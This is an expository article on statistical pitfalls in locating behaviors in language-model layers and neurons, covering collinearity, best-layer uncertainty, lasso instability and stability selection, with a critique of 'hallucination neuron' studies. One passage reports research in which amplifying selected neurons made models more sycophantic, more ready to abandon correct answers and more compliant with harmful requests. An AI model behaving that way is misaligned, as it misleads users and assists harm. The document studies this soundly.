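One way to find where a model encodes something is to give a regression all the layers at once and see which ones get the largest weights. Suppose the outcome is $y = \sum_j \beta_j x_j + \varepsilon$, where $x_j$ is a score from layer $j$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ has variance $\sigma^2$. Least squares estimates $\beta_j$ using only the part of $x_j$ that the other layers can't predict. If the other layers explain a share $R_j^2$ of the variance of $x_j$, only $1 - R_j^2$ of it is left, so

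$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\beta_j) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar x_j)^2} \times \frac{1}{1 - R_j^2}.$$

The second factor is the variance inflation factor. With a single neighbor, $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two layers. A layer in the middle of a network has a neighbor on each side, so its own contribution is even harder to isolate. The last column below assumes that layers $k$ steps apart have correlation $r^k$.

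| Correlation between adjacent layers | Variance inflation, one neighbor | Variance inflation, neighbors on both sides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 4.6 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 19.5 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99.5 |

Suppose a regression uses two layers with a correlation of 0.95, both scaled to have variance 1, and 100 examples with noise of variance 1. Each weight has a standard error of 0.32, compared with 0.10 if the layers were uncorrelated. The sum of the two weights has a standard error of 0.10, while their difference has one of 0.63. The data therefore give a good estimate of the combined weight but a poor estimate of how it is split between the layers. If the true weights are 0.5 and 0.1, the estimates come out in the wrong order in about 26% of samples. The regression still predicts well because an error in one weight offsets the error in the other, so good predictions are no evidence that the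 weights are right. A lasso, which sets most weights to zero, will tend to keep one of the two layers, and which one it keeps can change with the sample.

The best-known use of such weights is in Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is a 2018 Google language model whose large version has 24 layers. For each of eight linguistic tasks, they trained a classifier on a weighted average of all the layers,

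$$h = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell,$$

where $\gamma$ is a learned scale and the weights $s_\ell$ are positive, sum to 1, and are learned together with the classifier. They read a larger weight as evidence that the layer contains more information about the task. Parts of speech had the earliest center of gravity, followed by phrase structure, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference (which expressions refer to the same thing). This is roughly the order in which older language software carried out the same steps.

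The variance inflation formula doesn't apply exactly to these weights, since the classifier isn't a linear regression, but the same ambiguity exists. Moving a small weight $\delta$ from layer 12 to layer 13 changes the average by only $\delta$ times what layer 13 added. Leaving out rescaling, the average can also be written in terms of the layers' separate updates:

$$\sum_{\ell} s_\ell h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k} u_k \sum_{\ell \ge k} s_\ell.$$

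Each layer's update is weighted by the total weight on that layer and all later ones. A large weight on layer 13 therefore includes the updates from all of layers 1 to 13, so it doesn't show that layer 13 itself produced the relevant information.

Tenney and colleagues' second measure shows how much this matters. They trained a series of classifiers, each with access to one more layer than the last, and recorded the improvement from each addition. For many tasks, the largest improvements came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. They attribute the early gains to the many examples that can be guessed from shallow cues. They also observed that the largest weights tend to fall on or just after the last layers that bring an improvement, as the formula above would predict. The two measures put the tasks in a similar order but locate the information many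 layers apart. The main text gives no confidence intervals or repeated training runs for the weights.

de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, repeated the analysis on a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, each with 12 layers. The order of tasks was roughly the same. The weights formed smooth curves over the layers, although the classifier has no information about which layers are adjacent, and the curves for parts of speech and for dependencies were nearly the same on two different datasets. So the overall shape of the curves is reproducible, and the weights are not simply noise.

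But smooth curves would also appear if neighboring layers were too similar for training to separate their weights. When training starts from equal weights, the weights of two nearly identical layers receive nearly the same update at every step, so they stay close together. A stable peak at layer 7 could therefore appear even if the information became available at layer 5. De Vries and colleagues conclude that information is more spread out than the peak suggests.

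Learned weights don't necessarily make better use of the layers either. *Reading Between the Layers* (Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned mix of all layers with the last layer alone in 191 matched settings. The mix scored 0.683 on average and the last layer 0.692, even though training could in principle have put all the weight on the last layer.

### Finding the peak takes more data than finding the effect

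Most researchers avoid joint weights by scoring each layer separately and reporting the best layer. Each layer's score is then stable, but which layer scores highest can still be very uncertain.

Suppose that a score at layer A has a correlation of 0.50 with some outcome, such as whether the model's answer is false. Layer B, next to it, has a correlation of 0.95 with A and is related to the outcome only through A, so its correlation with the outcome is 0.50 × 0.95 = 0.475. To detect A's correlation with 80% power in a two-sided test at 0.05, a researcher needs about

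$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{z_A}\right)^2 = 3 + \left(\frac{2.80}{0.549}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

examples, where $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$ is a transformation that makes the errors of a correlation approximately normal.

Showing that A's correlation is higher than B's requires a test for dependent correlations, because both layers are scored on the same examples. In the version that Xiao-Li Meng, Robert Rosenthal and Donald Rubin published in 1992, the required number is

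$$n = 3 + \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2(1 - r_{AB})\,h}{(z_A - z_B)^2}, \qquad h = \frac{1 - fm}{1 - m},$$

where $m$ is the average of $r_A^2$ and $r_B^2$, and $f = (1 - r_{AB})/(2(1 - m))$. Here $m = 0.238$, $h = 1.30$ and $z_A - z_B = 0.0328$, which gives about 950 examples. That is more than 30 times as many as it takes to show that layer A matters at all.

With 29 examples, B has a higher correlation than A in about a third of samples. If A has a neighbor like B on each side, at least one of them has a higher correlation than A in more than half of samples. With 100 examples, at least one still does in about a third of samples.

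A higher correlation between the layers makes the comparison more precise, because their errors cancel, but it also shrinks the gap between them, which matters more. The variance falls in proportion to $1 - r_{AB}$ and the squared gap in proportion to $(1 - r_{AB})^2$, so the number of examples needed to tell the layers apart grows as $1/(1 - r_{AB})$. At a correlation of 0.99, it is about 4,700.

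Published curves tend to show the plateau this arithmetic suggests. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether a reasoning model would get a hard mathematics problem right. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random correct attempt above a random incorrect one. In Qwen3-4B, the best of 36 layers was layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.7264 (95% interval 0.7079 to 0.7445). This interval overlaps those of most neighboring layers. Qwen3-8B also peaked at layer 23, with an AUROC of 0.7124.

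Both models' curves are broad plateaus, so the match between them does not confirm that layer 23 is special. Predictive V-information, which measures how much usable information a restricted type of probe can extract, peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues describe the result as a plateau and use layers 23 and 24 together. They could not distinguish the pair's performance from that of layer 23 alone.

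Batra and colleagues collected 617 curves of probe performance by layer, from 25 mostly small models and 13 datasets. For each curve, they recorded the layer where performance peaked and the earliest layer where it was within 0.01 of the peak. The table shows how often each of these two layers fell in the first third of the network for some groups of curves.

| Models and task | Curves | Peak in first third | Within 0.01 of peak in first third |
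|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoders trained to fill in missing spans, text classification | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Encoders trained to fill in masked words, text classification | 56 | 54% | 88% |
| Decoders (models like GPT-2), multiple-choice questions | 24 | 46% | 100% |
| Encoder-decoders trained on sentence similarity, multiple-choice questions | 12 | 33% | 100% |

For the decoders, the peak fell in the first third of the network less than half the time, although an early layer scored nearly as well in every case. These curves may be flat simply because small models have little information about the answers at any layer. In the first row, by contrast, the peak was always early and the last layer scored at least 0.18 lower on average, so a claim about early layers is well supported.

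Claims about broad regions are much more reliable than claims about single layers. With 100,000 labels, Wu and Wei found that the best layer for detecting true statements was not the last in any size of Qwen2.5, and that probing the best layer instead of the last reduced error by 0.018 to 0.085. But when a layer is chosen for its high score, that score is usually too high. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), choosing the layer on separate data lowered the score by 0.034 on average.

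### Comparing two layers directly

Researchers often argue for a particular layer by reporting that an effect is significant there and not at the layer before. Suppose patching has an average effect of 0.30 at layer 15 and 0.25 at layer 14, each with a standard error of 0.14. The p-values are 0.03 and 0.07, so only layer 15 passes the usual threshold, but neither test shows that the difference of 0.05 between the layers is more than chance. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern argued in a 2006 paper that the difference between "significant" and "not significant" is often not itself significant.

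The right calculation uses the difference on each prompt. If the two layers' scores have equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, their average difference has a standard error of

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{diff}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}.$$

At $r = 0.95$, the standard error of the difference is 0.044 in the example, and the p-value is 0.26. Treating the layers as independent would give a standard error of 0.20 and a p-value of 0.80.

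Requiring two confidence intervals not to overlap is too strict a test for a difference between layers. The AUROC interval for Qwen3-4B's layer 23 is 0.0366 wide, so another layer with an equally wide interval would have to differ by 0.0366 for the two not to overlap. A test that treated the layers as independent would need a difference of 0.026. If the two AUROCs had a correlation of 0.95 across resamples, a paired test would need only 0.006. The overlap that Subhnil and colleagues report therefore doesn't prove that the neighboring layers are equally good, and a paired comparison on the same attempts might settle the question for some of them.

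For a measure such as AUROC, which isn't an average over single examples, the researcher can compare two layers with a paired bootstrap. The researcher resamples the examples with replacement, scores both layers on the same resample, records the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times.

Pairing also shows how few examples may help distinguish two layers. When the score is accuracy, only examples that one layer gets right and the other gets wrong can do so. De Vries and colleagues trained a part-of-speech probe on each of 13 levels in each of two models. All 26 probes were right on 85% of the test words, so every difference they found between layers came from the other 1,720 words.

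### Reporting the layers that could be best

Instead of naming one layer, a researcher can report every layer that the data don't rule out as the best. Let $M_\ell$ be the measured performance at layer $\ell$. Layer $\ell$ stays in the set if no other layer beats it clearly, meaning that for every other layer $k$,

$$\frac{M_k - M_\ell}{\mathrm{SE}_{k\ell}} \le c,$$

where $\mathrm{SE}_{k\ell}$ is the standard error of the paired difference. With 36 layers, each layer has 35 competitors, and dividing the 5% error rate equally among them gives $c = 2.98$. If the errors are roughly normal, the set then contains the truly best layer in at least 95% of samples. Economists use a related method, the model confidence set, to compare forecasting models.

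Suppose layer 23 has the highest score, ahead of layer 24 by 0.002, layer 22 by 0.004 and layer 17 by 0.018, with paired standard errors of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.005. Dividing each gap by its standard error gives ratios of 0.7, 1.3 and 3.6. With a threshold of 2.98, layers 22 and 24 stay in the set of layers that could be the best, and layer 17 drops out. This threshold is higher than necessary when layers are correlated, and bootstrapping the largest ratio gives a lower threshold.

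A simpler summary is the share of bootstrap samples in which each layer ranks first. "Layer 23 ranked first in 31% of bootstrap samples, and one of layers 20 to 26 did in 94%" is much more informative than "the peak was at layer 23". These shares are descriptive, though, and don't come with the 95% guarantee.

Neither summary shows which layers are good enough to use. With few examples, nearly every layer could be the best, and with a million, the set may contain a single layer whose lead of 0.0005 is too small to matter in practice. A fixed margin, like the 0.01 that Batra and colleagues use, is more helpful if the researcher chooses it before seeing the curve.

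### Layers are not independent data points

Some analyses treat each layer as a data point. A researcher might plot an effect against another property of each layer in a 32-layer model, find a correlation of 0.6, and report p = 0.0003. That p-value is valid only if the 32 points are independent, and they aren't when the values change slowly from layer to layer. Two such curves can easily rise and fall together by chance, as two unrelated stock prices can.

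Statisticians who work with time series correct for this with an effective sample size. If $\rho_k$ is the correlation between values $k$ steps apart, the average of $n$ values is as precise as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right)\rho_k}$$

independent ones. For the correlation between two series, the product of their two autocorrelations takes the place of $\rho_k$. The table applies both versions to 32 layers, assuming that the correlation $k$ layers apart is $r^k$.

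| Correlation between adjacent layers | Effective layers for an average | Effective layers for a correlation between two curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 11.1 | 19.5 |
| 0.80 | 4.1 | 7.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.6 | 2.3 |

At 0.95, the correlation of 0.6 is based on the equivalent of about two points, which can't establish a trend because any two points lie on a straight line. The formula is only approximate for so few layers, and estimates of $\rho_k$ from a single curve are poor. Even so, trends across layers, including one in a study of fake citations discussed later, need much stronger evidence than the number of layers suggests.

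It is usually better not to count layers as data points. The researcher can calculate the trend separately for each model, or for each independent prompt if the claim is about one model, and then test whether the average trend differs from zero. The sample size is then the number of models or prompts, and the correlation between layers no longer matters because each curve contributes only one number.

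### What a cluster of significant layers means

Brain researchers have a very similar problem with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages at the scalp hundreds of times a second and produces consecutive readings that are strongly correlated. To test whether two conditions differ anywhere in the recording, many researchers use the cluster-based permutation test that Eric Maris and Robert Oostenveld described in 2007, and the same test can be applied directly to layers.

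Suppose a researcher has 20 models with the same number of layers and, for each model, a curve showing the difference between patching a target behavior and patching a control at each layer. The researcher calculates a t-statistic at every layer, keeps the layers above a threshold such as 2.0, and joins consecutive ones into clusters. A cluster's mass is the sum of its t-statistics.

If the behavior made no difference, each model's curve would be as likely to appear upside down as right side up. To compare the observed cluster mass with chance, the researcher flips the sign of whole curves at random, which preserves the correlation between layers, and records the largest cluster mass. The researcher repeats this thousands of times. If 60 of 5,000 random flips produce a mass at least as large as the observed one, p is about 0.012. Because each flip contributes only its largest cluster, the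 test accounts for looking at every layer. It is also good at detecting weak effects that extend over many layers.

A significant cluster shows that the conditions differ somewhere, but not where the difference begins or ends, because the cluster's edges depend on the threshold and the sample size as well as on the network. Suppose the t-statistics at layers 10 to 16 are 1.6, 1.9, 2.2, 2.9, 3.1, 2.4 and 1.8. With a threshold of 2.0, the cluster runs from layer 12 to layer 15. A threshold of 1.7 would extend it to layers 11 to 16, and one of 2.5 would shrink it to layers 13 and 14. With twice as many models and the same average effects, every t-statistic would grow by a factor of about 1.4, and all seven layers would pass 2.0.

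Jona Sassenhagen and Dejan Draschkow argued in *Cluster-based permutation tests of MEG/EEG data do not establish significance of effect latency or location* (2019) that the p-value from such a test applies to the hypothesis that the conditions don't differ at all. The test doesn't control the error rate for any individual time point in a brain recording. Similarly, a researcher who finds a significant cluster from layer 12 to layer 15 has not shown that layer 12 has an effect or that layer 11 has none. To claim that the effect starts at layer 12, the researcher would have to test directly whether the effect differs between layers 11 and 12.

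## Why sparse selection picks different neurons each time

Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, has 34 layers but 348,160 MLP neurons. To find the neurons involved in a behavior, researchers often fit one regression to all of them, usually with a lasso (L1) penalty, and keep the few that get nonzero weights. Many neurons carry overlapping information, so the lasso's choice among them can change with the sample, just as its choice among neighboring layers can.

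### How noise decides between two similar neurons

The lasso finds the weights $\beta$ that minimize

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert y - X\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j |\beta_j|.$$

Each row of $X$ holds the neurons' activations on one example, and $y$ holds the outcomes, such as whether each answer was false. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalizes the total absolute weight. Raising $\lambda$ sets more weights to exactly zero. For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers add the same penalty to a logistic regression, which has the same problem with similar neurons.

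If two neurons had identical activations, a weight of 0.3 on either one, or of 0.15 on each, would give the same predictions and the same penalty. Real neurons are never quite identical, so small differences break the tie. Suppose a researcher centers the variables and scales them to length 1. In the sample, neuron 1 has a correlation of $c_1$ with the outcome, neuron 2 has a slightly lower correlation $c_2$, and the two neurons have a correlation of $r$ with each other. As the penalty decreases, neuron 1 gets a weight first, equal to $c_1 - \lambda$. Neuron 2's weight stays at zero as long as its correlation with the remaining error is at most $\lambda$:

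$$c_2 - r(c_1 - \lambda) \le \lambda, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \lambda \ge \frac{c_2 - r c_1}{1 - r}.$$

Suppose both neurons have a true correlation of 0.50 with the outcome, and $r = 0.95$. With 100 examples, the two measured correlations typically differ by about 0.03. If they are 0.51 for neuron 1 and 0.49 for neuron 2, neuron 2's weight is zero at every $\lambda$ above 0.11. At $\lambda = 0.2$, neuron 1's weight is 0.31. The next sample is just as likely to give neuron 2 the higher correlation, and the researcher would then report a different neuron.

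At this penalty, the lasso keeps exactly one of the two neurons in roughly 60% of samples of 100 examples. With 1,000 examples, this happens in fewer than 10% of samples, because the measured correlations are closer together and both neurons get nonzero weights more often. But if the two neurons have a correlation of 0.99, the lasso still keeps exactly one in about 44% of samples of 1,000.

Some mistakes persist with any amount of data. Suppose two neurons with independent activations contribute equally to the outcome, and a third contributes nothing but has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The third neuron's covariance with the outcome is 1.2 times theirs, so in a large sample it gets a weight before either of them does. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, give the general condition for the lasso to recover the right set. For every irrelevant variable $k$,

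$$\left|\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)^\top (X_S^\top X_S)^{-1} X_S^\top X_k\right| < 1,$$

where $S$ is the set of relevant variables. In this example the left side is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so no value of $\lambda$ reliably gives the right answer.

Selection can be unstable even without correlated predictors. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) generated an outcome from three independent variables with weights of 1, 0.75 and 0.7, and added no noise. With 1,000 examples per run, the variable with weight 0.7 entered the lasso before the one with weight 0.75 in roughly 20% of runs, so a researcher who kept only the top two variables would have picked the wrong second one in those runs. Independent variables still have small chance correlations in any finite sample, and these were enough to reverse a close ranking.

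LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a lasso to many slightly altered copies of the input. To make its selections more stable, Zhou and colleagues tested at each step whether the leading variable was significantly ahead of the runner-up, and generated more copies if it wasn't. If the lead has a p-value of 0.2 and the target is 0.05, this takes about 3.8 times as many copies. For one patient in a medical dataset with 600 variables, the average Jaccard index between repeated top-five lists rose from 0.18 to 0.78. Interpretability researchers can also generate more prompts, but prompts from the same few templates would help much less.

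### Strong signals can split the vote

Running the lasso on many subsamples and trusting the neurons it selects most often can make an important group of similar neurons look unimportant. The lasso may select different members of the group in different subsamples, so each member can have a low selection count.

Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, proved this for a simple case. The outcome depends on a hidden signal $Z$ and, slightly less strongly, on an observed variable $X_3$. The researcher can't observe $Z$ but has two equally good proxies for it, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each of which is $Z$ plus a little noise. Under their conditions,

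$$P(X_1 \text{ enters first, then } X_3) \ge \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{(\log n)^{3/2}}{n^{1/4}},$$

where $C$ depends on the variance of the outcome. The same holds for $X_2$. As $n$ grows, the lasso almost always selects $X_3$ and one of the two proxies, each with a probability close to 1/2. Across subsamples, $X_3$ therefore appears nearly every time and each proxy about half the time, even though either proxy predicts the outcome better than $X_3$ does.

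The theorem describes a limit and guarantees little for samples of ordinary size, since the fraction on the right is still 1.6 when $n$ is a million. It also assumes that the proxies become more alike as the sample grows, since otherwise both would eventually get weights. But Faletto and Bien found the same effect in a simulation with 200 examples. They created ten proxies with a correlation of 0.9 with the hidden signal, ten weaker variables that really affected the outcome, and 80 irrelevant ones. Many of the weak variables were selected more often than the proxies.

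When $m$ neurons carry the same signal equally well, each one's selection rate tends toward $1/m$. If ten neurons carry the same strong signal, for example, each might appear in 10% of subsamples, while an isolated neuron with a weak signal appears in nearly all of them.

### Ways to make the selection more stable

The elastic net, which Hui Zou and Trevor Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a penalty on squared weights, $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2$, to the lasso objective. Splitting a weight of 0.3 into two weights of 0.15 leaves the L1 penalty unchanged but cuts the sum of squares from 0.09 to 0.045, so the solution tends to spread weight across similar neurons. In the example with correlations of 0.51 and 0.49, keeping $\lambda = 0.2$ and adding $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ gives the two neurons weights of 0.14 and 0.10. If noise reverses the correlations, the weights swap but the selected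 set stays the same. However, the list of selected neurons is longer, and it doesn't show which of them the model uses.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed stability selection, which works with the lasso or any other selection procedure. The researcher draws a random half of the examples, runs the lasso, records the selected neurons, and repeats this about 100 times. The final list contains every neuron selected in at least a share $\pi$ of the runs. According to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, values of $\pi$ between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results.

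The method also comes with a bound on errors. If the lasso selects $q$ of $p$ neurons on average, the expected number $V$ of irrelevant neurons on the final list satisfies

$$E(V) \le \frac{q^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,p}.$$

The bound comes from splitting the data into two halves. If all irrelevant neurons are equally likely to be selected, and the lasso does no worse than guessing, each has at most a $q/p$ chance of being selected in one half and at most a $(q/p)^2$ chance of being selected in both. A neuron selected in a fraction $\pi$ of all halves must be selected in both halves of at least a fraction $2\pi - 1$ of the splits. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, an irrelevant neuron reaches that fraction with probability at most $(q/p)^2/(2\pi - 1)$. Summing over at most $p$ irrelevant neurons gives the bound.

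With 1,000 neurons, 20 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 0.5 false selections. At the same threshold, the lasso could select 527 of Gemma 3 4B's 348,160 neurons per run and the bound would still be below 1.

The bound may be too optimistic for real neurons. It requires the irrelevant neurons to be exchangeable, meaning they all have the same statistical relationship to the selection procedure. But an irrelevant neuron that closely tracks a relevant one is much more likely to be selected than one that doesn't. Statisticians disagree about how much this matters. *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014) describes the condition as restrictive but apparently far from necessary, and Meinshausen and Bühlmann found that the bound worked well on real data. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) describes the assumptions as unachievable in practice and predicts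 that the error control will work less well when variables come in groups.

*Variable selection with error control* (2011), by Rajen Shah and Richard Samworth, avoids the condition by changing what counts as an error. Their version always uses both halves of each split, and it bounds the number of selected variables that the lasso would rarely pick from a random half of the data. This guarantee concerns repeatability, so a neuron that merely tracks the relevant one doesn't count as an error if the lasso picks it often from random halves of the data.

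Stability selection removes a lot of noise. Meinshausen and Bühlmann took data on 4,088 genes in 115 bacterial samples and shuffled all but six of the genes across samples, so that only those six could be related to the outcome. A lasso with the best-predicting penalty selected 14 of the shuffled genes. With stability selection, the first four genes to stand out were all unshuffled. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied each gene's penalty at random between runs, all six unshuffled genes ranked ahead of every shuffled one. *A Stable Lasso* (Nouraie, Zhu and Muller, 2025) argues that random penalties may add variability of their own. It proposes lower penalties for variables that rank highly in a preliminary analysis that accounts for correlation, although the result then depends on that ranking being right.

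Stability selection and its error bound don't fix vote-splitting. Faletto and Bien's cluster stability selection addresses it by counting votes for groups of neurons. The researcher first clusters neurons with similar activations, then runs the lasso on random halves of the data as before. A cluster gets a vote whenever the lasso selects at least one of its members. If ten similar neurons are each selected in 10% of runs, and every run selects one of them, the cluster's selection rate is 100%. The researcher then reports the cluster and can use a weighted average of its members as a single predictor. The error bounds carry over, with clusters in place of neurons. This method seems best suited to localization claims because its results match what the data can show, which is that something in a group of similar neurons predicts the behavior.

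Another option is to report several complete answers. Suppose the outcome depends on one of two indistinguishable neurons together with one of three others. Six pairs then fit equally well. Stability selection with a low threshold would return all five neurons as if they formed one set, while a high threshold could return none. Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2025), in *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, propose returning all six pairs. Their method runs the selection on many subsamples and records the share $w_m$ of runs that chose each complete set $m$. It then returns every set that could lead by a margin after a small change in the shares:

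$$\left\{m : \mathrm{dist}(w, R_m) < \varepsilon\right\}, \qquad R_m = \left\{v : v_m \ge \max_{k \ne m} v_k + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{2}}\right\},$$

where $v$ ranges over all possible lists of shares. When two sets are well ahead of the others, this means returning the runner-up if its share is within about $0.7\varepsilon$ of the leader's.

For any dataset, Adrian and colleagues prove a limit on how often removing one randomly chosen example would produce a collection with nothing in common with the original. With $B$ subsamples, each containing a fraction $\rho$ of the $n$ examples, and $|M|$ candidate sets, the limit is

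$$\delta = \frac{|M| - 1}{|M|\,\varepsilon^2}\left[\frac{\rho}{(n-1)(1-\rho)} + \frac{16e^2}{B}\right].$$

They tested the method on measurements of 11 proteins in 759 cells, using a version of the lasso that selects connections between proteins. Removing a single cell changed the selected network 45.3% of the time. With the inflated argmax, the collections selected before and after the removal had no network in common only 0.8% of the time, and each contained 1.58 networks on average. This low rate is an empirical result. The formula doesn't guarantee it, because at the $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 they used, the formula gives a limit far above 1. The method may be hard to apply to hundreds of thousands of neurons, because two subsamples may rarely select exactly the same set.

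### Hallucination neurons

The best-known recent claim from sparse selection concerns hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a language model. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, December 2025) reported that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict when it was hallucinating, and that these neurons influenced a broader tendency to go along with users.

The H-Neurons paper sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each MLP neuron, it measured the size of the neuron's contribution as a fraction of the size of its layer's MLP output, and averaged this separately over the answer words and all other words. It then trained a logistic regression with an L1 penalty to separate the answer words of false responses from everything else, and called the neurons with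 positive weights "H-Neurons".

In their version of Gemma 3 4B, the chosen neurons numbered about 35, or 0.10 per thousand. A classifier using them detected false answers with 76.9% accuracy on TriviaQA, the trivia questions it was trained on, compared with 62.0% for the same number of random neurons. It also beat random neurons on biomedical questions and on questions about things that don't exist. Results for the other five models were mostly similar, although in Llama 3.1 8B the chosen neurons did worse than random ones on questions about nonexistent things (43.1% against 50.6%).

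Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. In Gemma 3 4B, however, the rate of abandoning correct answers rose and then fell.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues tested whether this kind of selection identifies particular neurons. They repeated it on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using TriviaQA, biomedical questions (BioASQ) and web search questions (NQ-Open). With their labels and penalty, the lasso selected only 4 to 10 of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, depending on the question set.

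They ran five diagnostics. For each selected neuron, they looked for unselected neurons with similar activations. They repeated the selection on bootstrap samples. They refitted the regression with a squared penalty, which gives every neuron some weight, to see whether the selected neurons still ranked at the top. They compared the effect of intervening on the selected neurons with the effect of intervening on random neurons from the same layers. They also compared the neurons selected for different datasets and models. The table gives Gemma's results for the first three diagnostics.

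| Questions | Neurons selected | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Mean Jaccard index between bootstrap selections | Also top-ranked with the squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close counterpart that the lasso left out. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, even in a search of so many neurons. If the activations were unrelated and roughly normal, the largest of 348,159 correlations would be only about 0.2 with 500 examples. But Cavus and colleagues don't report how often randomly chosen neurons have such counterparts, so the overlap may be typical of the whole network.

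A Jaccard index of 0.47 means that two selections of ten neurons have about six in common. That overlap is too small to support a claim about ten particular neurons, but it is far above chance, since two random sets of ten would almost never share even one. The estimates are also rough, because Cavus and colleagues used only five bootstrap samples, which give ten pairs that aren't independent. The difference between 0.69 and 0.45 may therefore be due to chance.

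The disagreement with the squared penalty is harder to interpret because that penalty spreads weight across groups of similar neurons. If a selected neuron belongs to a large group, every member of the group ranks low, even if one of them drives the behavior. Agreement of 0% to 25% is a sign of overlapping neurons, but it doesn't show that the lasso picked the wrong ones.

### What held up

Gemma's selected neurons still worked for detection on new examples, with AUROCs of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. Each classifier also did better than chance on the two datasets it wasn't trained on, and the TriviaQA classifier reached 0.868 on BioASQ. The BioASQ classifier scored much lower on the other two datasets (0.626 and 0.646) than on its own, so it may partly rely on something peculiar to BioASQ.

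Gemma's selections for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance, and one of those four also appeared in MedGemma's selection for BioASQ. Gemma's selections for NQ-Open and BioASQ shared no neurons, yet the NQ-Open classifier reached 0.809 on BioASQ. This is probably the study's clearest evidence that different neurons can carry much the same information about false answers.

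The intervention results are much weaker. Cavus and colleagues measured accuracy after turning off the selected neurons, doubling their activations, or intervening on random neurons.

| Model and questions | No change | Selected neurons off | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

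Turning off Gemma's selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and turning off random neurons lowered it by 1.4, so only 1.0 point is specific to the selection. In MedGemma, turning off random neurons changed accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as turning off the selected ones, but in the opposite direction.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the selected neurons have a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but they tested those neurons against no change (p < 0.001 for Gemma and p = 0.026 for MedGemma), not against random neurons. They used McNemar's test, which compares how many answers changed from right to wrong with how many changed from wrong to right. This is the same mistake as calling one layer special because its effect is significant and its neighbor's isn't. A direct test might still find a difference, but it would require the individual answers, not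 just the published averages.

If these neurons promote false answers, turning them off should raise accuracy, or at least not lower it, but accuracy fell in both models. This may be because a less compliant model declines to answer more often, and Cavus and colleagues count refusals as wrong. But then doubling the activations should have produced more attempts to answer, and that lowered accuracy slightly too. One would expect both interventions to lower accuracy if they disturbed neurons that the model uses for ordinary processing.

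Gao and colleagues intervened only on neurons with positive weights, while Cavus and colleagues intervened on every neuron with a nonzero weight, which can include neurons that are more active when the answer is right. Gao and colleagues also chose the strength of their penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed, which favors neurons whose suppression does little harm there. Gao and colleagues' main claim was about compliance, which Cavus and colleagues didn't measure. The re-examination therefore neither confirms nor refutes the original causal claim. It does show that a short list of neurons can predict false answers well even when other neurons could also do so.

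### Features that change with the training seed

Some researchers avoid individual neurons because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For an activation vector $h$, it computes

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

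where $z$ holds the strength of each feature and is mostly zeros, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. Training makes $\hat{h}$ as close to $h$ as possible. This is sparse selection with an extra source of instability, because training has to find the features as well as decide which ones are active.

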